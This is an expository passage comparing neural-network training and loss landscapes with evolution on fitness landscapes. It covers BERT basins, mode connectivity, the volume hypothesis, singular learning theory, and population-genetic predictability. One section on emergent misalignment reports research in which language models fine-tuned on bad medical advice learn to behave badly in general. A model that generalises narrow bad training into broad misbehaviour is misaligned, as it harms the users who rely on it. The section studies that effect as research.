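The copies in the smaller group treated a sentence largely as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group were more sensitive to grammar but were not always right. They were more likely to treat any clause inside a true sentence as true, although "if the dog barked, the cat ran" does not imply that the dog barked. With groups of these sizes, two copies chosen at random belong to the same group 79 per cent of the time.

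More training would probably not have united the groups. Juneja and colleagues followed another set of BERT copies as they learned to recognise questions with the same meaning. Some copies near the boundary between two groups drifted towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly separated from the other group. A curved path of low loss still joined the two groups of sentence-judging models, but networks along it did badly when sentences shared words but not meaning. Gradient descent had found models with better strategies than those at many nearby points with equally low loss.

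The basin explains only part of the difference in behaviour. Within the larger group, accuracy on sentences that share words had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that group membership accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation among all 100 copies. The smaller group was also slightly worse on ordinary questions, so membership may partly reflect general quality. In the experiment on questions with the same meaning, ordinary test scores separated the two groups more cleanly than scores on the special test of word order.

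Fine-tuning does not always produce separate basins. Among 48 copies of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was disconnected from the rest, and it did better than the others on unfamiliar sentences. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more pretraining, showed no clear groups. The groups also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest. That first step has only one basin, so all the copies began the second step from nearly the same place.

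### Does a barrier mean a different strategy?

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as a different background in a picture, leave both unaffected. They conjecture that two trained networks must rely on different features if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of units. They prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data.

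For larger networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures. The box's position revealed the correct class, so a network could use it and ignore the rest of the picture. Straight lines between networks trained with the boxes and networks trained without them crossed loss barriers, even after unit matching, but curved low-loss paths joined them.

They then fine-tuned box-reading networks on pictures without boxes. At small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed connected to their starting point and kept using the box when one was present. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped relying on the box. Lubana and colleagues therefore designed a method to create a barrier. It penalises the network unless the loss rises on the line back to its starting weights, and it also pushes the network to represent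 pictures with and without boxes similarly. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, for networks whose original training included boxes in 60 per cent of the pictures. Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a deliberate barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
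| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, different picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two networks look equally good on pictures without boxes. Only the other rows show that ordinary fine-tuning left the original strategy in place. Besides the barrier, the method needed the second penalty to select the right features.

Later evidence supports a weaker connection than the one conjectured. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers with higher barriers between them had less similar internal representations, but that representations still differed somewhat when there was no barrier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, still calls the connection a conjecture. The experiments with boxes also used an artificial cue that is much easier to learn than the pictures themselves, and few natural cues can be separated so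 cleanly.

The conjecture applies only after researchers have accounted for every symmetry, so a barrier that remains after unit matching does not prove that two networks use different features. Lubana and colleagues accept that networks with different strategies can be linearly connected, particularly if the strategies are about equally complex, so networks without a barrier between them are not necessarily similar. Direct tests on altered inputs, like those in the table, are still the more reliable way to find out which features a network uses.

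## Does training find the functions that fill most of weight space?

The BERT copies in the two loss basins did about equally well on ordinary questions, so low loss alone does not explain why 88 of the 100 ended in one basin and 12 in the other. More weight settings may produce one strategy than the other. Evolving RNA tends to find shapes that many sequences produce, and training may likewise tend to find functions that many weight settings produce. Researchers call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. According to the volume hypothesis, the functions that fit the training data fill very unequal shares of weight space, and training tends to find those with the largest shares.

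Even in a network with two weights, some functions fill more of weight space than others. Suppose the network outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and no otherwise, and we draw each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. There are eight ways to label the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A quarter of the draws give yes for all three inputs, and a quarter give no for all three. Four other labellings get an eighth of the draws each, and the last two are impossible. If the training data label (1, 0) yes, three labellings still fit, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Two random networks that fit the data then agree on all three inputs with probability (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.375.

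### Random weights on a small task

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured how much of weight space each function fills. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

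If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. In fact some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln N)

where N is the number of possible functions. Here ln N is about 88.7, so the formula gives the most common function a probability of 1.1 per cent and the tenth most common 0.11 per cent. Two untrained networks would compute the same function about once in 4,800 pairs. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although this extends the formula far beyond the functions they could sample. The common functions were all simple, in line with the simplicity bound that also describes RNA shapes, and drawing the weights from a different distribution changed the result very little.

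A bias towards simple functions helps only if the target function is simple. When trained on a complex target, the network did poorly on inputs it had not seen.

They also used the volume of weight space to put a limit on a network's errors. Let P_fit be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If training picks at random from the weights that fit, the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

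−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P_fit) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples. Take 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05. If P_fit is e^(−1000), the error is at most 9.6 per cent. If the labels are coin flips, P_fit is typically about 2^(−10,000), and the limit rises to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. For a network sorting handwritten digits into two classes, the estimated limit was 13.4 per cent and the actual error 2.3 per cent. For CIFAR-10 photographs the figures were 48.5 and 32.0 per cent. The limits are loose, but they correctly identify the harder task.

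### Does gradient descent find the same functions?

Gradient descent does not pick at random from the weights that fit, so the limit applies to it only if it gives similar results to random picking. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two function by function in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, which works on small batches.) They trained a network a million times, from different random weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training pictures and stopped once the network labelled them all correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test pictures and treated each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible patterns of answers as a separate function.

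Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 pictures, so the team could not sample them directly. They instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both gradient descent and random sampling. A function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other training methods and network designs, and on film reviews and pictures of clothing.

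If 50 functions share 90 per cent of the probability, two runs give identical answers to all 100 pictures at least 1.6 per cent of the time (0.9²/50), and more often if some of the 50 are more common than others. Part of this repeatability comes from accuracy, since two networks that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. The researchers found that errors on different pictures were roughly independent, and that some pictures were much harder than others. The match between the two methods may therefore reflect little more than the same pictures being hard for both. This shared difficulty is still evidence for the volume hypothesis, because the random sampling involved no gradient descent.

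### Weakening the bias

Agreement of this kind cannot show that the bias causes good performance, because some other property of the networks might be responsible. A better test is to change the bias and see whether performance changes too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using networks with tanh units. Spreading these networks' random weights more widely weakens their bias towards simple functions.

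They returned to the task with seven yes-or-no inputs, training networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and testing them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner with no bias, which picks at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

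Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so those that take ten more bits to describe are about a thousand times as numerous. If each is also a thousand times less likely, the two groups are equally likely overall, but if each is only 32 times less likely, the complex group is 32 times as likely as the simple one. The two effects nearly cancelled in the networks with the stronger bias, which left simple functions with a fair chance, while complex functions were more likely overall in the networks with the weaker bias.

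The spread of the initial weights affects both the bias and how gradient descent proceeds, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the bias. Even a strong bias did not make the exact function repeatable. Over 1,000 starts, both kinds of network found many different functions, though runs of the same kind shared a tendency towards simple or complex ones.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this kind of preference also occurs outside neural networks. A high-degree polynomial can pass through almost any set of points, but if the penalty on each term grows with its power, the polynomial will still fit a straight line to points that lie on one.

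### Guessing until the data fit

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gave some indirect evidence for the volume hypothesis before researchers tested it directly. The study trained one network design with 11 gradient methods and two other methods, and every resulting network did far better on new data than a linear model. But all 13 methods searched for a solution, and they might have shared a tendency to find ones that work well on new data.

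In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with random guessing. They drew every weight of a small image classifier, LeNet, at random between −1 and 1, and kept only the networks that labelled every training picture correctly. The tasks had two classes and between 2 and 32 training pictures. LeNet has over 10,000 weights, enough that it could fit the training pictures and still get all 10,000 test pictures wrong, but the guessed networks did about as well on the test pictures as networks trained by gradient descent.

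Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only within narrow bands of loss, after rescaling the weights of each layer. They rescaled the weights because, once a network's answers are all correct, multiplying its weights by a large number lowers the loss without changing any answer. Without the bands, gradient descent did much better, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

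Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the starting weights had hurt the trained networks' performance. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for such a network and make its outputs large. Once its answers are right, the loss and its slope are tiny, so training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 networks that fitted 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the networks trained by gradient descent classified an average of 83.6 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 82.8 per cent for those found by guessing. With a standard choice of starting weights, the average for gradient descent rose to 96.3 per cent. Guessing did not improve, because the scale of a layer's weights does not change which answer this kind of network gives.

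These results partly support both sides. Coin flips would score about 50 per cent on this task. The parameter-function map adds about 33 percentage points, and gradient descent adds another 13. But the strong form of the hypothesis, that training finds good functions only because they fill most of the available space, fails here. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and it nearly always improved them. The best functions must therefore fill a small part of the weight space that fits the data.

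Gradient descent did better in wider networks, while guessing did about the same. In deeper networks, guessing did worse, and gradient descent did the same or worse. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for very small training sets. However, in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of neural networks, guessing provably gets worse with width and better with depth.

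*Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts Chiang's result but objects to the title of Chiang's paper. The result holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. On this reading, the loss values matter less than how the architecture maps weights to functions.

### Why would a large network favour a small explanation?

A theorem in Madhow and Wang (2026), *Deep lifts*, helps to explain why guessing works at all. Suppose a small network, with width w and depth d, can reproduce the correct answers, and we draw weights at random for a larger network, of width W and depth D, until it fits n training examples. With high probability, its error rate on new examples is then at most about

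wdWD/n

ignoring logarithms and constants. Doubling the larger network's width roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles the examples needed for the same guarantee.

This is because a large network can contain the small one in a vast number of ways. If a spare unit's outgoing weights are close to zero, its incoming weights can take almost any value without affecting the network's answers. Each spare unit therefore adds many dimensions in which the weights can vary freely, while a function that needs every unit has no spare dimensions of this kind. Populations on a neutral network can vary with similar freedom.

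Madhow and Wang proved a similar result for training data in which some of the labels are wrong. The network has to reproduce the wrong labels too, but it can still be right on most new examples if few enough labels are wrong. These results all concern guessing and don't directly show how gradient descent behaves.

Guessing weights also becomes impractical as the training set grows. If each guess labelled two-class pictures by coin flip, one in 65,536 would fit 16 pictures, one in 4.3 billion would fit 32, and about one in 10^301 would fit 1,000. A bias towards the right functions improves these odds, but not by enough. For larger training sets, Chiang's team used methods that improve a network by random trial and error, and these also did about as well as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since such methods search step by step.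 The comparison with 10,000 training pictures relied on the infinite-width approximation. Nobody has sampled the weights of a large language model in this way, so any claim that volume explains what such models learn is an extrapolation.

### When does a better fit outweigh simplicity?

So far every function either fitted the data or did not. In practice one region of weight space may fit slightly better while another is larger. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives each region a score:

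score = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ is the region's effective complexity. The region with the lower score is favored.

The formula describes sampling in which each setting θ of the weights has probability proportional to e^(−nL(θ)), where L(θ) is its loss. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that the chance of landing in a region is then proportional to the total of e^(−nL(θ)) over all the settings in it. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's lowest loss, L, contribute much. If the volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, these settings have a volume of about n^(−λ), and the region's total is about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The score is minus the logarithm of that total.

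A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as ε falls. The toy loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is below ε in a strip around a curve, and the width of the strip is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. The loss (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² is below ε in a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Both losses have two weights, but in the first the weights can move along the curve without raising the loss. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues for this reason that networks with far more weights than data are less oversized than they look.

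Suppose a simple region has L = 0.101 and λ = 10, and a complex region fits slightly better, with L = 0.100 and λ = 20.

| Training examples | Score of simple region | Score of complex region | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170.1 | 238.2 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,215.1 | 10,230.3 | Simple |
| 200,000 | 20,322.1 | 20,244.1 | Complex |

The complex region's advantage in fit grows in proportion to n, while its penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to ln n. The two are equal when 0.001n = 10 ln n, at about n = 117,000.

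Small differences in score produce large differences in probability. At 110,000 examples the simple region is still about 440 times as probable as the complex one, and at 125,000 the complex region is about 2,000 times as probable as the simple one. Two independent samples would therefore fall in the same region more than 99 per cent of the time at either size, but only half the time at the crossover. More data can change which region is likely, with the outcome highly repeatable both before and after the change.

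The formula omits smaller terms and holds for large n. It also assumes that the sampling has had time to settle, but gradient descent starts from particular weights and may never reach the winning region. Huang and Deng add that the noise in gradient descent varies with direction and with the current weights, so training may not settle into such a distribution.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

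Emergent misalignment may be a case where training favors a general solution over a narrow one. A language model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit its training data by learning to give bad medical advice and otherwise behaving as before, or by learning to behave badly in general. Models often learn to behave badly in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts in a survey had found this highly unexpected. It also reports the effect in three families of models, in models with as few as 500 million weights, and with fine-tuning that only adds one simple adjustment to a single weight matrix.

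In 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues asked why the narrow solution is so rare. They first showed that it exists. When they penalised a model for changing its answers on other subjects during fine-tuning, it learned to give bad medical advice and little else. They then compared this model with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, using two measurements:

- **Efficiency** is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
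- **Stability** is how well the solution withstands random disturbances to what fine-tuning added. The same disturbance raised the loss less in the general solution.

The volume hypothesis would predict both results. A solution that tolerates disturbance has more low-loss settings around it, and one that needs only a small change lies closer to where fine-tuning starts. But neither result measures volume directly, and being close to the pretrained model is a different advantage from having a large volume. Pretraining may simply have left the model with a representation of bad behaviour that is easy to switch on. Either advantage could help explain why none of the 29 learning-rate schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reduced the misbehaviour without raising the training loss.

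## How much depends on the way of searching rather than on the landscape?

Gradient descent found networks that did better on new pictures than those found by guessing, although both methods searched the same loss landscape. Populations can also search the same fitness landscape in different ways, depending on their size, which mutations arise most often and whether individuals exchange genes. Any of these factors can change how often evolution repeats itself, even if every genotype keeps the same fitness.

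### Population size

Evolution on a given landscape can be most predictable at intermediate population sizes. Szendro, Franke and colleagues (2013), in *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size*, simulated evolution on a measured landscape of eight sites in the genome of a fungus, *Aspergillus niger*. They used entropy to measure how much the routes and endpoints varied. As population size increased, the entropy fell and then rose again. The same pattern appeared on simple model landscapes.

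The pattern depends on how often single and double mutants arise. If each of N individuals acquires a particular mutation with probability μ, that mutation arises Nμ times per generation, and a particular pair arises together Nμ² times. If μ is 1 in 100,000, each mutation arises about once in 100 generations in a population of 1,000, so chance largely determines which useful mutation arises first. In a population of 10 million, each arises about 100 times per generation. All the useful single mutations are present at once, and the most beneficial one usually outcompetes the others. Biologists call this competition clonal interference.

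In a population of 100 billion, even a particular pair of mutations arises about ten times per generation. Eight sites with two alleles each allow only 8 single mutants but 28 double mutants, which can also skip an unfit intermediate. *Optimal population size allows maximum predictability of evolution* (2013) attributes the loss of predictability to the larger number of combinations, though Arjan de Visser, one of the researchers, describes the loss as slight in *Insights from a slowly maturing project*.

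Very small populations are unpredictable for another reason, which is that chance overwhelms selection. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) describes a model with three possible first mutations. If the favoured one spreads first with probability p and the other two are equally likely, two populations take the same first step with probability

P₂ = p² + ½(1 − p)²

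Both p and P₂ are 1/3 in the smallest populations and approach 1 in large ones. When p is 0.9, P₂ is 0.82. Over a range of intermediate population sizes, where mutations are rare but selection is strong, P₂ hardly changes.

A more predictable search does not always reach a higher peak. *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* (Handel and Rozen, 2009) reports simulations in which large populations often got stuck on local peaks, while small ones took more varied routes and could find higher peaks. De Visser recalls an experiment in which some small bacterial populations improved slowly at first but eventually overtook populations 50 times as large, though only where the food was complex.

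How a population is arranged in space also matters. *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* compared well-mixed bacteria with bacteria in patches joined through a central hub. Mutants with large benefits were more common in the well-mixed bacteria when populations were large, but more common in the hub arrangement when populations were small.

### Which mutations arise most often?

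Two populations can share a mutation because it is very beneficial or because it arises very often. In *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*, Schenk, Zwart and colleagues (2022) separated these causes by letting *E. coli* populations of two sizes evolve resistance to cefotaxime for about 500 generations. Seventy-two populations had about 2 million cells each, and the other 24 were a hundred times larger.

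Evolved clones shared 34 per cent of their mutated genes on average but only 11 per cent of their exact mutations, and both figures were higher in large populations. Large populations more often shared changes to single DNA letters, while small ones more often shared large deletions and duplications.

Schenk and colleagues estimated that beneficial deletions and duplications arose about 320 times as often as beneficial single-letter changes, but that the single-letter changes gave about three times the advantage. If mutations spread one at a time, the chance that a given type spreads first is roughly proportional to how often it arises times the advantage it gives. A deletion or duplication would then spread before a single-letter change about 99 per cent of the time. By the same estimates, a beneficial single-letter change arose about once every 23 generations in a small population but about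 four times per generation in a large one, so large populations nearly always had some of these better mutations available.

This difference affected what could evolve later. The bacteria carried a beta-lactamase gene whose enzyme did little against cefotaxime. Small populations often deleted the gene, while large ones more often acquired mutations that made the enzyme effective. The dose needed to stop the bacteria doubled 7.2 times on average in small populations and 12.8 times in large ones. The researchers raised the dose as each population adapted, so large populations also received higher doses. But among populations of the same size, the dose did not predict the share of deletions and duplications.

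Frequent mutations can make evolution repeatable even in small populations. *Clonal Interference and Mutation Bias in Small Bacterial Populations in Droplets* found that the same genes mutated in separate populations of about 27,000 bacteria. Strains with a mutation rate 30 times higher also acquired rarer mutations with larger benefits.

Mutation rates can also make the route that appears most common depend on when researchers look. Bauer and Gokhale (2015), in *Repeatability of evolution on epistatic landscapes*, modelled two routes to a double mutant, one of them through an unfit intermediate. Populations could still take that route if its mutation rate was high enough. In one case the other route was more common overall, but most of the earliest double mutants came through the unfit intermediate, so an experiment that stopped early would have misidentified the usual route.

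### Recombination and changing environments

Lenski's bacteria do not exchange genes, so useful mutations that arise in different cells have to compete. Sexual reproduction can combine them in one offspring, but it can also separate mutations that work only together. Suppose A and B are harmful alone and helpful together. A rare AB individual will nearly always mate with one that has neither mutation. If offspring inherit each gene independently, a quarter of them will be AB. A pair with two offspring will therefore produce half an AB offspring on average, so the combination dies out unless it more than doubles fitness. The double mutants that open extra routes in very large asexual populations would therefore often fail in sexual ones, unless the two genes are close together and so usually inherited together.

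The effect of population size may also be weaker in sexual species. *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability* reports an experiment in which populations of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, founded by 500, 50 or 5 individuals, were given a new bacterial food. After 15 weeks, fitness was not significantly less repeatable in the populations with fewer founders. Fitness was measured by population size, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same genes changed.

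All these searches assume that the landscape stays fixed. Biologists call a landscape that changes with the environment a fitness seascape. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the term to tumours under treatment in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity* (2024) simulated pathogens whose new variants lose their advantage as hosts become immune to them. One test of predictability is how often a variant that reaches 50 per cent of infections goes on to take over. If its past rise doesn't help predict its future, it takes over half the time. In the simulations, the proportion came close to half when variants lost their advantage much faster than selection could spread them.

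In the model of *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014), trait values remain predictable even as the best value changes, if selection towards it is strong and the change is slow enough. Populations can then follow the same changing best value, although their genomes may diverge.

### A single peak that takes too long to reach

If a landscape has one peak, every adaptive walk that finishes must end there, but some walks may never finish in practice. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, proved this for landscapes that have sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis. Such landscapes have a single peak, and every genotype has a direct uphill path to it of at most n steps, where n is the number of sites, but a population may not take that path.

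In Kaznatcheev's construction, a population that always acquires the most beneficial mutation available takes exponentially many steps. The construction starts with a small landscape on which the walk takes k steps and adds two sites. The population takes the original k steps, and then the two new sites mutate. These mutations reverse which alleles are preferred at the old sites, so the population needs another k steps to undo its earlier changes, for a total of 2(k + 1). Two sites need 2 steps, four need 6 and six need 14. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) gives the general count as 2^(n+1) − 2 steps for 2n sites. For 120 sites, at one step per second, the walk would take about 73 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe.

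The peak is only two mutations from the start, and both steps are uphill. The population does not take this path because another mutation always offers a larger gain. Since the rule involves no randomness, all populations follow the same route, so the search is perfectly repeatable even though it never reaches the peak.

A less greedy search can reach the peak in far fewer steps. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) studied landscapes where the sites have an order and the best allele at each site depends only on earlier sites. Until a population on such a landscape reaches the peak, at least one site lacks its peak allele while all the sites before it have theirs, and a single change corrects it. If the population takes random uphill steps, each step makes such a change with probability at least 1/n, where n is the number of sites.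 The walk therefore takes at most n² steps on average, or 14,400 for 120 sites. On some of these landscapes, the number of steps a greedy search takes grows exponentially with n.

Random uphill walks also fail to reach the peak quickly on other single-peaked landscapes. Kaznatcheev also argues that on some rugged landscapes no evolutionary process could find even a local peak quickly, though this depends on an unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently. He suggests that hard landscapes could explain why fitness keeps rising in Lenski's flasks. But Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature, because nobody knows whether such landscapes are common, or even exist, outside mathematics. They also regard the models as gross oversimplifications of evolution.

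### Where does a population spend its time in the long run?

A real population can leave a peak, where an adaptive walk would stop, because a slightly harmful mutation sometimes spreads by chance. Given unlimited time, the population would visit every connected genotype repeatedly. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, calculated the fraction of time it would spend at each. Their result requires mutations to be so rare that nearly all individuals share one genotype, a condition that *Population genetics of translational robustness* states as population size times mutation rate being far below 1.

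In the Moran model, where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, the share of time spent at genotype i is

pᵢ ∝ fᵢ^(N − 1)

where fᵢ is its fitness and N is the population size. The proof in *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) compares movement in opposite directions. In the long run, a population moves from A to B as often as from B to A. If both mutations arise equally often, the time spent at each genotype must make up for any difference in how likely the mutations are to spread. The mutation from A to B is (f_B/f_A)^(N − 1) times as likely to spread as the reverse one, so the population spends that many times as long at B.

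Suppose there are only two genotypes, and one is 0.1 per cent fitter.

| Population size | Time at the fitter genotype | Two populations match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Barton and Coe compare population size to the inverse of temperature in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2009). A small population is like a hot object, in which random motion often overcomes differences in energy.

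A population may take far too long to reach this long-run state. In the first two-peak example, where the peaks have fitness 1.02 and 1.03, an adaptive walk ends on the higher peak 60 per cent of the time. In the long run, a population of 1,000 is on that peak over 99.9 per cent of the time. But with a mutation rate of one in a million, crossing from the lower peak to the higher one takes roughly half a billion generations. Until then, two populations are on the same peak about 52 per cent of the time, as expected from the adaptive walk's 60 per cent.

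By the same rule, a common phenotype can beat a fitter one if the population is small enough. All genotypes with the same phenotype have the same fitness, so *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) multiplies the fitness term by the number of genotypes that produce the phenotype. If one phenotype has a thousand times as many genotypes as another that is 1 per cent fitter, the common one dominates in populations below about 700 and the fitter one above that. Even in much larger populations, the common phenotype may evolve first, because mutation produces it sooner.

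Selection can make a trait predictable without making the genotype predictable. *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013) calculates that when many sites affect a trait, populations can have very similar trait values but share little of their genotype, because many genotypes give nearly the same value.

### Does noise in training have the same effect?

Noisy gradient descent follows a similar rule in the special case where the steps are small and the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. The time it spends at weights θ is then proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T), where L is the loss and T is the strength of the noise. Less noise favours lower loss, as a larger population favours higher fitness, while more noise favours wide regions, as a smaller population favours phenotypes with many genotypes. For example, if two minima on a line have equal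 loss but one has a quarter of the curvature of the other, the weights spend two thirds of their time near the flatter one.

Real training noise is too uneven to meet these conditions. Huang and Deng note that it tends to be stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply, which helps drive networks out of sharp minima. Uneven noise can favor some solutions over others even where the loss is level. If the noise variance is twice as high in one half of a flat valley, the weights will spend only a third of their time in that half. This effect resembles the entropic barriers along low-loss paths.

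The noise in training can also disappear, whereas mutation and chance never stop acting on a population. At a solution that fits every training example exactly, the squared loss has zero slope for each example, so the network stops changing whichever examples are chosen. Developers also usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which keeps the network near the point it has reached.

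Batch size is only a partial counterpart to population size. Larger batches and larger populations both reduce random fluctuations, but a larger population also contains more mutants at once. The drop in predictability that Szendro and colleagues found came from those extra mutants, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same drop with very large batches.

### Robust genotypes and flat minima

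A robust genotype keeps its phenotype after most mutations, and a flat minimum keeps its low loss after small changes to the weights. In both cases, the search can favour solutions that tolerate such changes over others that perform equally well.

Erik van Nimwegen and colleagues showed in 1999 how this happens on a neutral network. In a simple example, four genotypes have equal fitness, and any mutation that leads outside the group is lethal. Three are neighbours of each other, and the fourth is a neighbour of only one of them. A population with few mutations drifts between them as a unit and spends a quarter of its time at each. In a large population with many mutations, more of the fourth genotype's offspring die, and its share falls to about 15 per cent. The average number of surviving neighbours rises from 2 to 2.17. Selection for robustness therefore occurs only when mutations are plentiful,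 whereas Sella and Hirsh's rule holds only when they are rare.

With enough mutation, robustness can even outweigh a higher rate of reproduction. Claus Wilke and colleagues (2001) demonstrated this with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors, and called it "survival of the flattest". Suppose type A reproduces 1.5 times as fast as type B, but 80 per cent of A's mutations are lethal, compared with 40 per cent of B's. If offspring have U mutations on average, the surviving offspring are in the ratio

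A : B = 1.5e^(−0.8U) : e^(−0.4U)

A leaves about 23 per cent more survivors than B at U = 0.5, but about 33 per cent fewer at U = 2. The two types leave equal numbers of survivors at about one mutation per offspring.

The flatness of a minimum depends on how the weights are scaled. Huang and Deng explain that in networks with common kinds of units, one can multiply the weights of one layer and divide those of the next by the same positive number without changing the function. In the toy network, the solutions (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both multiply the input by 1, but the steepest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first and about 20,000 at the second. Flatness therefore cannot by itself explain why a function does well on new data, although many researchers expect flat minima to do better. Robustness to mutations does not have this problem, because no rescaling can change the list of possible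 mutations of a DNA sequence.

Curvature still affects where training can settle. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent is unstable where the curvature exceeds 20 (2 divided by the step size), so it can stay at (1, 1) but not at (100, 0.01). The rate at which low-loss volume shrinks, λ, is a better measure for comparing functions. It is 1/2 at both solutions.

### How far does the comparison hold?

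Chance can separate two evolving populations at any generation. Because adaptive basins overlap, a population may have many possible endpoints, as in the DHFR landscape. Gradient descent with a fixed seed has only one endpoint, apart from small rounding differences, so two training runs separate only if someone changes the seed or disturbs a run. The closest biological counterpart to gradient descent with a fixed seed is a greedy walk, which always moves to the fittest neighbour.

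Genomes also change in discrete steps, without a gradient. Reciprocal sign epistasis can stop an adaptive walk because the walk cannot make two changes together, but gradient descent changes all the weights at once. In models of large populations, the time to cross a fitness valley depends mainly on how many mutations wide it is and much less on its depth, whereas the time for weights under steady, even noise to cross a barrier depends mainly on its height. The lack of a gradient matters less for results that depend only on how many settings produce each function, since networks whose weights were guessed also did well on new pictures.

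Unit permutations have no close genetic counterpart. Populations from one ancestor inherit their genes in the same places, so researchers can compare their DNA letter by letter without first working out which genes correspond. The closest case is duplicate genes, a small exception in which either copy may take on a new function while the other keeps the old one.

A pretrained model resembles a common ancestor because its copies inherit nearly everything from it and often remain in one loss basin. But the model is a single network, whereas an ancestral population may contain hidden variation that leads its descendants to evolve differently. Fine-tuned copies also do not compete within a run, so clonal interference has no counterpart. Architecture resembles biological development because both make some outcomes more common than others before training or selection acts. But an architecture normally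 stays fixed during training, while development depends on genes and can evolve.

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue that selection can alter the connections between genes much as learning alters the connections in a neural network. Past environments would then shape which forms development produces, and this could help populations adapt to new environments. Their argument is about how development changes over many generations, so it does not require fitness and loss landscapes to have the same shape.

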